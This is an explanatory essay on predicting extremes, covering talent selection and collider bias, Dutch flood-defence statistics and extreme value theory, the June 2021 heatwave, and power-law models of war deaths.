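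In a hypothetical group of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. If each of them has an 18% chance of becoming a senior international, 180 will do so. The other 99,000 have odds 49 times lower, or a chance of about 0.44% each, so about 440 of them also become senior internationals. Although a junior international is about 40 times as likely as another young athlete to reach the senior international level, about 71% of those who reach it were not junior internationals, almost exactly the share in the meta-analysis.

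Alex Dimakis accused the review of the base-rate fallacy, which here means ignoring how many more ordinary children there are than exceptional ones. The criticism seems unfair to the review's statistics, since the review explains this point itself, but it is partly justified when applied to the review's conclusion that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for elite training programmes. In the example, a programme that admits the 1,000 junior internationals gets 180 future senior internationals, whereas one that admits 1,000 of the other children at random gets four or five.

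Güllich and colleagues recommend looking for children with above-average but not top results and considerable practice in both their main discipline and others. This rule may identify some of the future champions whom current programmes miss. To show that it is better, someone would have to use it to select children and find that more than 18% of them succeed.

### A slower start at the very top

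The negative link comes from comparing adults at two very high levels. One comparison follows the results of 508 world-class and 420 national-class athletes from age 14 to 22, and those who became world-class started out behind. Another compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, using the citation rankings of their work over the 28 years before the award or nomination. The laureates were behind early in that period. In chess, the review compares players who ranked in the world's top three with those who ranked fourth to tenth. On the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, the top-three players were 62 points behind at age 14 and 48 points ahead at their peak.

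The predictors of success also seem to change between youth and adulthood. The better junior athletes had started their main sport younger, practised it more and practised other sports less than weaker juniors. Among senior athletes this pattern was reversed, and those who became world-class had on average played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. An earlier meta-analysis, Güllich (2021), found much the same contrast. It also found that games young people organised for themselves made hardly any difference to either youth or adult performance.

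These differences are moderate. The best adults started more slowly than other elite adults by about 0.4 to 0.6 SD, depending on the field, and their advantage in breadth of practice is of similar size. But a Gaussian model predicts that the best adults started faster. If early and adult performance correlate at 0.4, and world-class athletes are one SD better than national-class athletes as adults, they should also have been about 0.4 SD better when young. The gap between prediction and observation is therefore about twice the reported difference.

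Güllich and colleagues suggest several ways in which a broad, slow start might help. Children who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. Varied practice may also make them better learners, which would help them later. And they may be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy.

The review also rejects regression to the mean and range restriction as explanations for its results, because neither would explain a negative link. This is correct for two jointly Gaussian measures, where restricting the range of either one pulls a positive correlation towards zero but never below it. The critics' objection, however, concerns a different statistical artefact.

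### How selection can reverse a correlation

Statisticians call a variable a collider if two others both influence it. Looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can create a negative relation between its two causes, or reverse a positive one. Healthcare Economist's *what is collider bias* (2022) gives Berkson's paradox as another name for this. A common example is film stars. If either talent or good looks can make an actor famous, the less handsome stars will tend to be more talented, even if looks and talent are unrelated among actors generally.

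Michel Nivard applied this to the review in a 2025 preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. According to Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, he argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection." A reader's comment on the website The Common Reader explains that if people can enter an elite sample through early success, adult success or a mixture of the two, anyone in the sample who was mediocre when young must be outstanding as an adult, while a former prodigy may have only a moderate adult record.

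Whether selection reverses the correlation between early and adult performance depends on how people are selected. Suppose the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. Among the top 1% by the sum of the two, the correlation is −0.55. But among the top 1% by adult performance alone, range restriction only weakens it to 0.18. The slope of early performance on adult performance does not change, so the best adults should still have had the highest average performance as children.

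A commenter in a forum thread that colincooke started on the review raised the same objection. He wrote that the review seemed to select people only by their adult performance, and that if so, Berkson's paradox does not explain the result. Another commenter replied that the review had lumped together people who were elite as children, as adults or at both ages. That is true of the overlap figures, which combine studies of young stars with studies of adult ones, but both groups in the comparisons behind the negative link consist of successful adults.

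The critic on The Common Reader also agrees that a sample of adult elites, traced back to childhood, would avoid the problem. The chess comparison meets that standard. Nivard's mechanism could still apply to the other comparisons, but only if early success affected who entered the samples in some less obvious way.

### More than one road to the top

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, argues more broadly that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor. It reasons that because few adults reach the top, and many factors and different routes lead there, studying only those who succeed can produce misleading trade-offs, shrink real relationships, and make weak positive and weak negative effects look alike. The preprint reproduces these patterns in simulations and in records that follow chess players and athletes over time. The strength of the patterns varies considerably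 with who remains in the sample and which cutoff defines the elite.

In a Gaussian model, the link between each cause of success and adult performance keeps its sign however many causes there are, so having several causes is not enough to reverse the link between early and adult performance. But among elite adults, the causes do trade off against each other. Those who made slow early progress will tend to have some other advantage, such as broad practice, because they would not otherwise have got so far. This could partly explain the review's finding that slow progress and broad practice go together among top athletes.

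The relationship between childhood and adult performance can reverse at the highest levels if different routes to success produce results that vary by different amounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early specialists have an average adult performance of +0.5 SD, with an SD of 0.8, while children who spread their practice across several activities average 0, with an SD of 1.2. Then 27% of the specialists exceed +1 SD, compared with 20% of the others, but the proportion above +3 SD is seven times as high among the children with broad practice. If the specialists also performed better as children, strong early performance would be associated with better adult performance in general but a lower chance of reaching the very top.

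If broad practice itself causes the wider spread, it would be the better choice for anyone trying to produce Olympic champions, even though it would make the average child a slightly worse athlete. But changing a child's training would not change the odds of becoming a champion if different kinds of children simply choose different routes.

### Which explanation fits which comparison

The athletes are the largest group and the hardest to judge. The review defines world-class and national-class by adult results, so if childhood and adult performance were simply a positively correlated Gaussian pair, the world-class athletes should also have performed better as children. But early success may determine who stays in a sport long enough to have adult results. Promising juniors get coaching and places in squads, while slow starters have little reason to continue unless they show exceptional improvement.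 The national-class group would then contain many former junior stars and few slow starters.

Selective dropout alone could produce the observed difference. If early performance and adult potential have a correlation of 0.5, adults at +2.5 SD and +4 SD in potential would average +1.25 and +2.0 SD in early performance without dropouts. If people stay in the sport only when their two scores add up to at least 4.5, those averages become +2.5 and +2.1. The better adults then appear to have been worse juniors by 0.4 SD, about the size of the effect in the review. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a real advantage from a broad start would look the same in these data. Distinguishing the two explanations requires following a whole cohort of young athletes, including those who quit.

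Nivard's explanation fits the Nobel comparison better. A scientist can earn a nomination through a long, highly cited career or through a single great discovery, so nomination probably does depend on both early and later success. Nominees who were rarely cited early on would have needed a bigger discovery to be nominated, and bigger discoveries tend to win prizes.

The review also compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors. If the national award tends to go to younger scientists, it favours those who rose quickly, so its winners would again be selected for early success. In another comparison, the review finds more outside pursuits among 510 laureates than among 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society and the National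 Academy of Sciences. The records may be unequal, however, because biographers take more interest in the hobbies of Nobel laureates.

The chess players come closest to being selected on adult performance alone, so neither Nivard's argument nor dropping out explains much of the 62-point gap between the two groups. Chance is the most likely explanation, since the groups have only 15 and 9 players. The gap would be at least two standard errors only if ratings at age 14 had an SD below about 75 points, which seems low for players who were 14 in different decades. Viswanathan Anand, whom the review cites as unremarkable in his early years, turned 14 in 1983, before computers had changed how children learn chess. A commenter on The Common Reader points out that he played for India's senior team at 15 and was national champion at 16. His early rating may reflect when and where he grew up more than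 a slow start.

Selection is therefore a good explanation for the scientists, a plausible one for the athletes and a poor one for the chess players. The chess result, however, is too uncertain to need much explanation. A real change at the top is still possible, particularly in sport, where the review has the most evidence.

### Predicting one gifted child

A teenager who competes in an international junior championship has about an 18% chance of reaching a senior one. The chance is about 0.4% for a young athlete who hasn't reached the junior level. These are averages over many sports and countries, and a coach who knows the child may be able to make a better estimate. Still, a junior international will probably not reach a senior championship, and missing the junior one doesn't prove that a child can't.

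The negative link can't be used for this prediction because it concerns people who came close to the top as adults, and nobody knows in advance which children will. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, agrees that the overlap is low but warns that a negative correlation within an elite-only sample does not support slogans such as "Early success hurts you". Güllich and colleagues themselves note that many world-class adults already performed above most of their peers when young.

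World-class athletes did more multi-sport practice than national-class ones, but that does not show what would happen if a particular child took up a second sport. Rutgers still recommends playing several sports, partly because children who train all year in a single sport risk burning out, which matters whether or not the child ever wins a medal. There is much less support for holding back a fast-improving swimmer in the hope of a higher peak later. If nothing else is known about two young swimmers, the one with the better results is still more likely to reach the Olympics.

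## Sea floods and record heat

Dutch sea dikes are about the best case there is for predicting extremes from ordinary observations, even though the target is a water level that the sea has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. How often the sea reaches a given height depends on a single distribution, so the problem of imperfectly correlated measures does not arise. Tide gauges have recorded the water level for more than a century, and the physics of storms is well understood.

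On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm from the north-west drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. The flood killed 1,836 people in that country alone, according to the book chapter *The 1953 Great Flood*. At Hook of Holland, where Rotterdam's shipping canal meets the sea, the water rose to 3.85 m above NAP, the Dutch reference level. Until then, engineers had usually built dikes half a metre to a metre higher than the highest recorded water level. This rule did not account for the length of the record or the probability of a higher flood. Within three weeks the government had set up a Delta Committee to plan new defences, and the committee soon asked the mathematician David van Dantzig for help.

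### A straight line on logarithmic paper

In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), van Dantzig started from a pattern that the engineer Wemelsfelder had found in 1939. When Wemelsfelder plotted the yearly frequency of high tides at Hook of Holland on a logarithmic scale, it fell along a nearly straight line as the level rose. This means the tail is exponential, with every further rise of a fixed size dividing the frequency by the same factor. The highest floods tended to lie beyond the line, which suggested that an unusual type of storm caused them. Van Dantzig's colleagues therefore fitted a new line to storms that had followed similar tracks:

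h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p

Here h is the level in metres and p is the chance that the sea exceeds it in a given year. Each additional 75 cm makes p ten times smaller. The line gives a level of 5.03 m for a chance of 1 in 10,000, and it implies that the sea exceeds the 1953 level about once in 270 years.

Reliable data went back only to 1888, so the return period was more than a hundred times as long as the record. Van Dantzig admitted there were "no grounds to assume that this extrapolation will hold in the long run". Friction might make the highest tides rarer than the line predicts, although the data showed no sign of this. He also tried a log-normal distribution, which fitted badly, and a distribution for yearly maxima, which used less of the data and did no better.

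The next question was how much safety was worth paying for. Suppose the sea now overwhelms the dikes with probability p₀ a year, and raising them by X metres reduces this to p₀e^(−αX). If a flood destroys goods worth V and the interest rate is δ per cent, all expected future losses are worth 100p₀Ve^(−αX)/δ today. If each additional metre of dike costs k, building higher pays until the next centimetre costs as much as it saves:

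X = (1/α) × ln(100p₀Vα / δk)

Van Dantzig's full version also allowed for economic growth and sinking land. Because of the logarithm, errors in the economic inputs matter little. He had no good way to put a value on human lives, for instance, but doubling V adds only about 25 cm to the best height. Wrongly assuming an exponential tail can cause a much larger error.

The most pessimistic combination of inputs gave 6.73 m, and van Dantzig considered about 6 m sufficiently safe. The Delta Committee chose 5 m, the once-in-10,000-years level. According to *The 1953 Great Flood*, the committee also agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report because it feared that the public would take a phrase like "once every 125,000 years" as a promise of safety for the next 125,000 years.

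A return period is another way of stating a yearly probability. The sea has about a 1% chance of exceeding the 10,000-year level in any century, including the first one after the dike is built. The Dutch coastal defences have held since 1953, but this is weak evidence that they meet the standard. By the rule of three, 73 years without a flood are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 1 in 24.

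### Three limiting forms for the largest value

Wemelsfelder's line was empirical, and other curves would also have fitted his data. Extreme value theory narrows the choice. In *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics*, de Haan (1990) recounts statisticians' theoretical and applied work on safe heights for the Dutch dikes.

Suppose F(x) is the chance that one observation is at most x. The largest of n independent observations is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The largest value tends to grow with n, so statisticians shift and rescale it, then check whether its distribution approaches a fixed shape as n increases.

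For example, if a quantity exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the largest of n values is at most x + ln n with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−x)), which is called the Gumbel distribution. Other starting distributions can lead to two other forms, but there are no more than three. If the rescaled maximum settles on any non-trivial distribution at all, it must be a case of the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

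G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ shifts the curve, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines how the tail behaves. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)).

| Shape | Limiting form | Upper limit | Distributions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ below 0 | Weibull | μ − σ/ξ | Uniform and some others with a fixed maximum |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Usually none | Exponential, Gaussian, log-normal |
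| ξ above 0 | Fréchet | None | Power laws, Student t |

For a power law, ξ is 1 divided by the tail exponent. Taleb's example of wealth, with an exponent of 2, has a ξ of 0.5. (Some authors reverse the sign of ξ, so a positive shape in their work means an upper limit.)

The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many different quantities all become roughly Gaussian. It is useful because it applies even when F is unknown. But van den Brink (2005) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models*, that the usual method keeps only the largest value of each year. That discards all but one of some 700 high tides.

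### Storms above a threshold

Another method uses every storm whose peak exceeds some high threshold u. If the maxima follow a GEV distribution, the heights by which storms exceed the threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto law, with the same ξ:

P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ = 0 this becomes e^(−y/σ), which is Wemelsfelder's straight line. The scale σ now describes the excesses, so it generally differs from the σ of the yearly maxima.

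If λ storms a year exceed the threshold on average, then λT storms do so in T years. The T-year return level is the height that an average of one of them exceeds. Setting the probability above equal to 1/(λT) and solving for the height gives

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0. Researchers use the same mathematics for rainfall, wind and, more recently, rare outputs of language models.

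To see how much depends on ξ, suppose one storm a year exceeds a threshold of 2 m and the scale is 0.3 m.

| Return period | Level if ξ = −0.1 | Level if ξ = 0 | Level if ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.6 m | 2.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 100 years | 3.1 m | 3.4 m | 3.8 m |
| 1,000 years | 3.5 m | 4.1 m | 5.0 m |
| 10,000 years | 3.8 m | 4.8 m | 6.5 m |
| 10 million years | 4.4 m | 6.8 m | 14.0 m |

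The three levels are within about 16 cm of each other at ten years, but up to 2.7 m apart at 10,000 years. The shape parameter ξ also determines how much further an already extreme flood is likely to rise. A flood that has passed 4 m rises another 30 cm on average if ξ is 0 and 56 cm if ξ is +0.1. If ξ is −0.1, it rises only 9 cm on average, because the water can never exceed 5 m.

A century of such data contains about 100 storms. The usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the difference between neighbouring columns, so the three shapes can barely be told apart. Four hundred years of data would only halve the error. Lowering the threshold adds storms, but the generalized Pareto law is accurate only far enough into the tail, and the smaller storms may give the wrong shape.

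### What a century of tides can settle

Van den Brink tested how much estimates of extreme surges could vary by chance alone. He used a climate model to simulate 5,336 years of storm surges at Delfzijl, in the north-east of the Netherlands, and divided them into 46 sets of 116 years, about as long as the real record. From each set he estimated the 10,000-year surge. The estimates ranged from 4.5 to 17 m, with a median of 8.5 m, although all the sets came from the same simulated climate. The real record gave 5.8 m. He concluded that an estimate accurate to within 10% would require about 1,000 years of data.

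The model's grid points were about 500 km apart, so its levels are not very reliable. Its high median suggests that its tail may be too heavy, which would exaggerate the scatter. But real measurements lead to a similar conclusion. In *Update van de statistiek van extreme zeewaterstand en wind*, De Valk and van den Brink (2023) split the Hook of Holland record at 1955. The two parts gave very different estimates for long return periods. Even with the whole record, the 95% interval from a generalized Pareto fit was about 2 m wide at 10,000 years and 6 m wide at 10 million.

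De Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, cite an even wider interval from a 1993 analysis that the Netherlands used for many years to design its coastal defences. It put the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland between 3.1 and 6.9 m. The lower end is below the level the sea reached in 1953.

The confidence intervals are least reliable when a warning matters most. A record that happens to contain no great storm gives a low estimate of the extremes and also a narrow interval around it. In the 2023 report, the generalized Pareto estimates from the whole record lie far outside the intervals calculated from the years after 1955. A planner with only those calmer decades would have built too low and been too confident about it. (A change in the storm climate could also explain the difference between the two periods, but de Valk and van den Brink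 found only weak evidence of one, and stations in the north show no such difference.)

### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat extremes as separate events, but one storm can last through several high tides. Analysts therefore count each cluster of high values once, or estimate the average cluster length and correct for it. These adjustments make little difference at Hook of Holland, because successive tides hardly cluster at the highest levels. Different sources of flooding may also coincide. Mathematisch Centrum's *Beschouwingen over stormvloeden en getijbeweging*, part of the Delta Committee's report, tests whether storm surges at Hook of Holland are independent of the flow of the Rhine.

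The climate also has to stay the same, or change in a way that analysts can correct for. De Valk and van den Brink remove the long-term rise in high tides from the record, assuming that the highest tides have risen by as much as the ordinary ones. They consider this assumption not quite correct but good enough. Future changes are a bigger problem. In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised planning for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 m by 2100. On van Dantzig's line, that rise would make the sea reach the present 10,000-year level about 7 to 50 times as often.

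Extrapolation also works only if the rarest events have the same kind of cause as the moderately rare ones. Ocean waves, for example, stop growing when they break in shallow water, so moderate waves are a poor guide to the largest ones there. By contrast, a rare type of storm could make the worst floods much higher than ordinary storms suggest. In simulations with doubled carbon dioxide, van den Brink's coarse model showed signs of "superstorms" that occurred less than once in 250 years and tended to dominate the 10,000-year wind speed. He found more evidence of them in a preliminary study with a more sophisticated model.

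Twenty years later, de Valk and van den Brink argued that the winter storms behind Dutch coastal floods form a continuum, with no sharp change at any particular strength. Their more detailed simulations support this for the present climate but leave open whether warming could bring a new kind of storm, the remnants of tropical cyclones, and change the shape of the tail.

### The heat of June 2021

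A heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada in late June 2021 caused between several hundred and more than a thousand excess deaths, according to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026). *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew, van Oldenborgh and colleagues, 2022) reports that several cities broke their temperature records by several degrees Celsius.

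Extreme value fits to temperatures often give a negative ξ, which implies an upper limit. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of France, calls this limit the maximal possible temperature and uses it to indicate the worst case for the power grid. In the Pacific Northwest, however, weather stations in 2021 recorded temperatures above the limits estimated from earlier years.

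*Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) shows how much these limits depend on the model. Accounting for spatial links between stations raised the limits and made the heatwave much easier to predict, but the 2021 maximum still exceeded the estimated limit at 10.3% of stations. A more elaborate model reduced this to 3.4%, compared with 9.4% in a version that ignored whether a station was in a city. A physical maximum should not depend on whether the analyst includes that variable. Each limit is the median of a range of estimates, so temperatures above it were not strictly impossible under the model.

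Such limits are very sensitive to ξ. In the sea-level example, if ξ is −0.1, the water can never exceed 5 m. If ξ is −0.05 instead, the limit rises to 8 m, even though the 100-year level rises by only 13 cm. A century of data cannot distinguish these two values of ξ, so it barely constrains the limit.

Several causes combined to produce the heat of June 2021. A strong ridge of high pressure formed, reinforced by heat released in a storm over the North Pacific. The sky was clear close to the longest day of the year. Sinking air and wind from the land added more heat, and the usual cool sea air was largely absent. *Extremes on Rewind* notes that earlier heatwaves had similar ingredients, but several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong this time, so the mechanism may not have been new. A century of records can easily contain no event that requires several strong ingredients at once.

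One response is to remove the upper limit. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) argues that most geophysical quantities have no sharp maximum, and that a fit with a negative ξ critically underestimates new heat extremes. Its modified distribution behaves like the GEV but has no upper limit, so it does not assign zero probability to a temperature that may occur next summer. But changing the distribution adds no information about the far tail, so the estimated probability of such a temperature still depends heavily on how the new tail is constructed.

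### Thousands of years of simulated weather

Computer simulations can supply storms that the historical record lacks. A weather model solves equations for how the atmosphere moves, and small differences in the starting conditions soon grow into different weather. If the model runs long enough, its storms become examples of what could have happened rather than forecasts of particular days.

De Valk and van den Brink used archived seasonal forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The archive has 25 to 50 seven-month forecasts from each month since 1981. They discarded the first month of every forecast so that the extremes in different forecasts would be independent, which left more than 8,000 years of simulated weather. They then fed the simulated wind and air pressure into a model of the North Sea to calculate water levels.

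Replacing 140 years of measurements with 8,000 simulated years could reduce the sampling error by a factor of √(8,000/140), or about 7.6. But simulating more years does not remove errors in the model itself. If simulated winds exert too little force on the sea, for instance, every simulated surge will be too low.

The solution was to take only the shape of the tail from the simulations. A simulation error that multiplies every surge by the same factor or adds a constant changes the location and scale but not the shape. Tide gauges give good estimates of the location and scale, but the shape is the most uncertain of the three when the record is short.

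This works only if the model errors are of that kind, and there is fairly good evidence that they are. Two atmospheric models with different resolutions and different treatments of the air near the sea surface gave values of ξ for the wind's force on the water that differed by only 0.026 on average. The shape of the simulated water levels also agreed with the measurements at five of six tide gauges. The exception was Delfzijl, on a small estuary, where the sea model seems to underestimate high surges. There is also a physical reason to expect a ξ near zero. Surges are roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, and ample evidence suggests that this square has a tail with a ξ of zero.

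In the 2023 report, this method gave a 10,000-year level of 4.61 m at Hook of Holland, with a standard deviation of 0.17 m. The previous official estimate was 5.09 m, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m. The improvement in precision is larger than the difference between these standard deviations, because the earlier assessment had already divided its uncertainty by three without a full justification.

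The new analysis also makes the 1953 flood look less exceptional. De Valk and van den Brink estimate that the sea at Hook of Holland exceeds the 1953 level about once in 900 years, which gives a 14% chance of it happening at least once in a 132-year record. Earlier estimates from measurements alone gave a higher frequency for such floods, because the 1953 storm strongly influenced the fitted shape.

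If 4.61 m is about right, the Delta Committee's 5 m was a good estimate for an extrapolation from 70 years to 10,000. On van Dantzig's line, the difference corresponds to a factor of about three in frequency. The new figure is for sea levels in 2019, so the gap would be somewhat larger if both figures used the same sea level. The straight line did well because it fixed the tail's shape at a value that now has physical support. Estimating the shape from the short record would have been riskier, since the record included the 1953 flood.

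Dutch standards have since become stricter, and coastal floods must now be rarer than once in 5,000 to once in a million years, depending on the location. Engineers need water levels for even longer return periods, partly because waves can cause a flood when the water is not at its highest. For the 10-million-year level, the simulations reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 2.4 on average compared with the same type of fit to measurements alone. They reduced it by a factor of 5.1 compared with a conventional generalized Pareto fit, but part of that reduction came from the different family of tails that de Valk and van den Brink used.

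The improvement is less than 7.6 because the location and scale still come from the tide gauges, and because the analysis allows for unknown errors in the simulated shape. De Valk and van den Brink call this allowance crude. It is based mainly on the difference between two models, so it could be too small if both have the same error.

Researchers also simulate extreme heat. *Extremes on Rewind* generates ensembles of 1,000 simulations that start from the final state of an extreme event, such as the 2021 heatwave. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) fits GEV distributions to ensembles of roughly 50 simulations, some from a conventional weather model and some from a machine-learning one. The fitted and simulated temperatures agreed closely, and the paper concludes that "we can safely extrapolate beyond the support of the data".

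That conclusion seems too strong if it relies on the close fit alone, because different tails can agree within the range of the data and diverge beyond it. A much larger ensemble is a better test, since researchers can count how many of its members exceed a temperature that the smaller one never reached. But the count only measures how often the model produces that temperature. A machine-learning model learns from past weather, so its simulations of heat beyond anything in its training data are also extrapolations.

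## Deaths in war

No two great powers have fought a major war against each other since 1945, or since 1953 if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts. Historians call this period the long peace. To judge whether it shows that large wars have become less likely, researchers must estimate how often an extreme occurs, as they do for floods. But deaths in war have a far heavier tail than sea levels, and researchers have no equivalent of storm physics to help them infer the tail's shape.

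### Pinker's case for a decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). After Taleb attacked it, Pinker restated his claims in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He says that wars between great powers and between developed countries fell almost to zero after 1945. He presents this long peace as a fact about the past and does not claim that another major war is impossible. Because great-power wars had grown steadily more destructive from 1500 until 1945, he sees the long peace as a sudden break rather than the latest stage of a gradual decline. He also accepts that the largest wars on record are unreliable evidence about the underlying power law.

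He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation. If luck were the explanation, France and Germany would be as likely to fight each other now as in earlier centuries. Countries had almost stopped seeking or gaining territory through war. Developed countries had cut conscription, length of service and military spending as a share of GDP, and their governments no longer considered war with each other a realistic option. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so they were not just explaining a lucky run after the fact.

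Pinker also separates the chance of war from its severity. War may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive, so he avoids saying whether the world is safer overall.

### A short record and long gaps

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argue that the historical record is too short to show a decline in war. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years, so six decades without one are weak evidence of change. They also found that the timing of large conflicts since 1500 fits a constant rate.

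The 93-year average is probably too long for the modern world, because for most of those two thousand years there were only a few hundred million people, and many early conflicts left no record. If conflicts came at a constant rate with an average gap of 93 years, the gaps would differ from 93 years by an average of only about 68 years, so the conflicts on the list are unusually bunched.

*No peace in our time?*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, raises this objection using deaths as a share of world population. By that measure, the paper's figures imply a conflict equivalent to 10 million deaths today about every 37 years, but no war since 1945 has been that deadly unless the highest estimate for Korea is correct. If such wars occur at a constant average rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is about 15%. Using the average gap of 52 years from the 2015 version raises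 that chance to 26%. The post concludes only that Cirillo and Taleb failed to disprove the long peace, which seems right.

The choice of starting point also matters. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb (2014)*, calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion, because almost any period looks calm if it begins just after an enormous war. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a nineteenth-century author who made the same mistake when he took nearly forty years of peace as evidence that wars were becoming rarer. He wrote shortly after the Crimean War, about sixty years before the First World War.

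### Testing for a change after 1945

In the mid-twentieth century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a simple model of war in which new wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed power law. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the long peace is compatible with this model, using the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

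He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The period after 1940 looks peaceful mainly because it followed the two world wars. Large wars were only slightly more frequent in the century before 1914 than after 1940.

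Clauset kept the historical starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. He repeated this many times to produce alternative histories in which nothing had changed in 1945. About 62% of them contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, and 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939. He then extended the simulations into the future. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), a later account of the same work, reports that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 years to become statistically significant, or up to 140 years in other versions of the model.

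The 62% figure may make the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it is the chance of a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. The claim that nuclear weapons or new institutions changed international politics in 1945 is about a particular period. If large wars arrive at the average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in 64 years chosen in advance is about 15%, so the long peace is still far from proof of a change.

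The test is also weak at detecting real changes. Clauset acknowledges this but concludes that any change in the underlying process "cannot have been a dramatic shift". That conclusion seems too strong for large wars. With five wars in 64 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true average gap runs from 5.5 to 39 years. The average gap from 1823 to 1939 was 6.2 years, so the rate may not have changed, or it may have fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

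### An exponent of 1.5 or 0.5

Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found an exponent of 1.53. As in his earlier work with Shalizi and Newman, this is the exponent of the probability density. The tail exponent is one lower, at 0.53.

Many readers confuse the tail exponent (0.53) with the density exponent (1.53). With a tail exponent of 0.53, about 1 in 61 of these wars is at least as deadly as the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data. Using 1.53 by mistake gives a chance of 1 in 144,000.

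Under the fitted law, wars have no finite average size, although they would appear to have one. A power law has a finite mean only if its tail exponent is above 1. Here, when the size doubles, the number of wars falls by a factor of only 1.44, while each war kills twice as many people. Wars with 2 to 4 million deaths therefore add about 39% more to the expected total than wars with 1 to 2 million, and each further doubling adds about 39% more than the one before, without limit.

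Cirillo and Taleb also report a figure of about 1.5, but theirs is the shape parameter ξ from extreme value theory, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent.

| Quantity equal to 1.5 | Tail exponent | Finite mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Density exponent, as in Clauset | 0.5 | No |
| Shape parameter ξ, as in Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | No |
| Tail exponent | 1.5 | Yes, but the variance is infinite |

Under Clauset's law, large wars have no typical size. A war that has killed 100,000 soldiers has a 69% chance of passing 200,000 deaths and a 30% chance of passing a million. A war that has killed a million has the same chances of passing two million and ten million.

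### Why averages mislead

Averages can be unreliable even when a finite mean exists. For a Gaussian, the error of a sample mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the error shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much.

The error in the average shrinks as the cube root of the sample size because of the largest value. In a sample of n values from a power law with tail exponent a, the largest is typically of order n^(1/a). When a is 1.5, this is n^(2/3), and the error in the total is of the same order. Dividing by n gives an error in the average of order n^(−1/3).

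Taleb calculates how many observations it takes to make an average as stable as that of 30 Gaussian ones. The number is 737 for a one-tailed distribution with an exponent of 1.5, and nearly 1.9 million for an exponent of 1.25. The problem remains even when the variance is finite, as *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives a figure of 543 for a one-tailed power law with an exponent of 3.

The sample mean also tends to be too low. Suppose an event usually costs $1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1,000. Its true average cost is about $2. In a sample of 100 events, there is a 90% chance that the expensive one never occurs and the average is exactly $1. In most of the other samples, it occurs once and the average is about $11. The sample mean is right on average over all possible samples, but a researcher with only one sample will usually get a figure that is too low. The same applies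 to heavy-tailed losses, because rare events account for much of the mean and most samples contain too few of them.

When the tail exponent is below 1, the sample mean does not converge as the sample grows. With an exponent of 0.53, doubling the number of wars in a sample typically raises their average size by about 85%. Clauset illustrates how such data look by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might think Americans were shrinking, until the next extremely tall person appeared.

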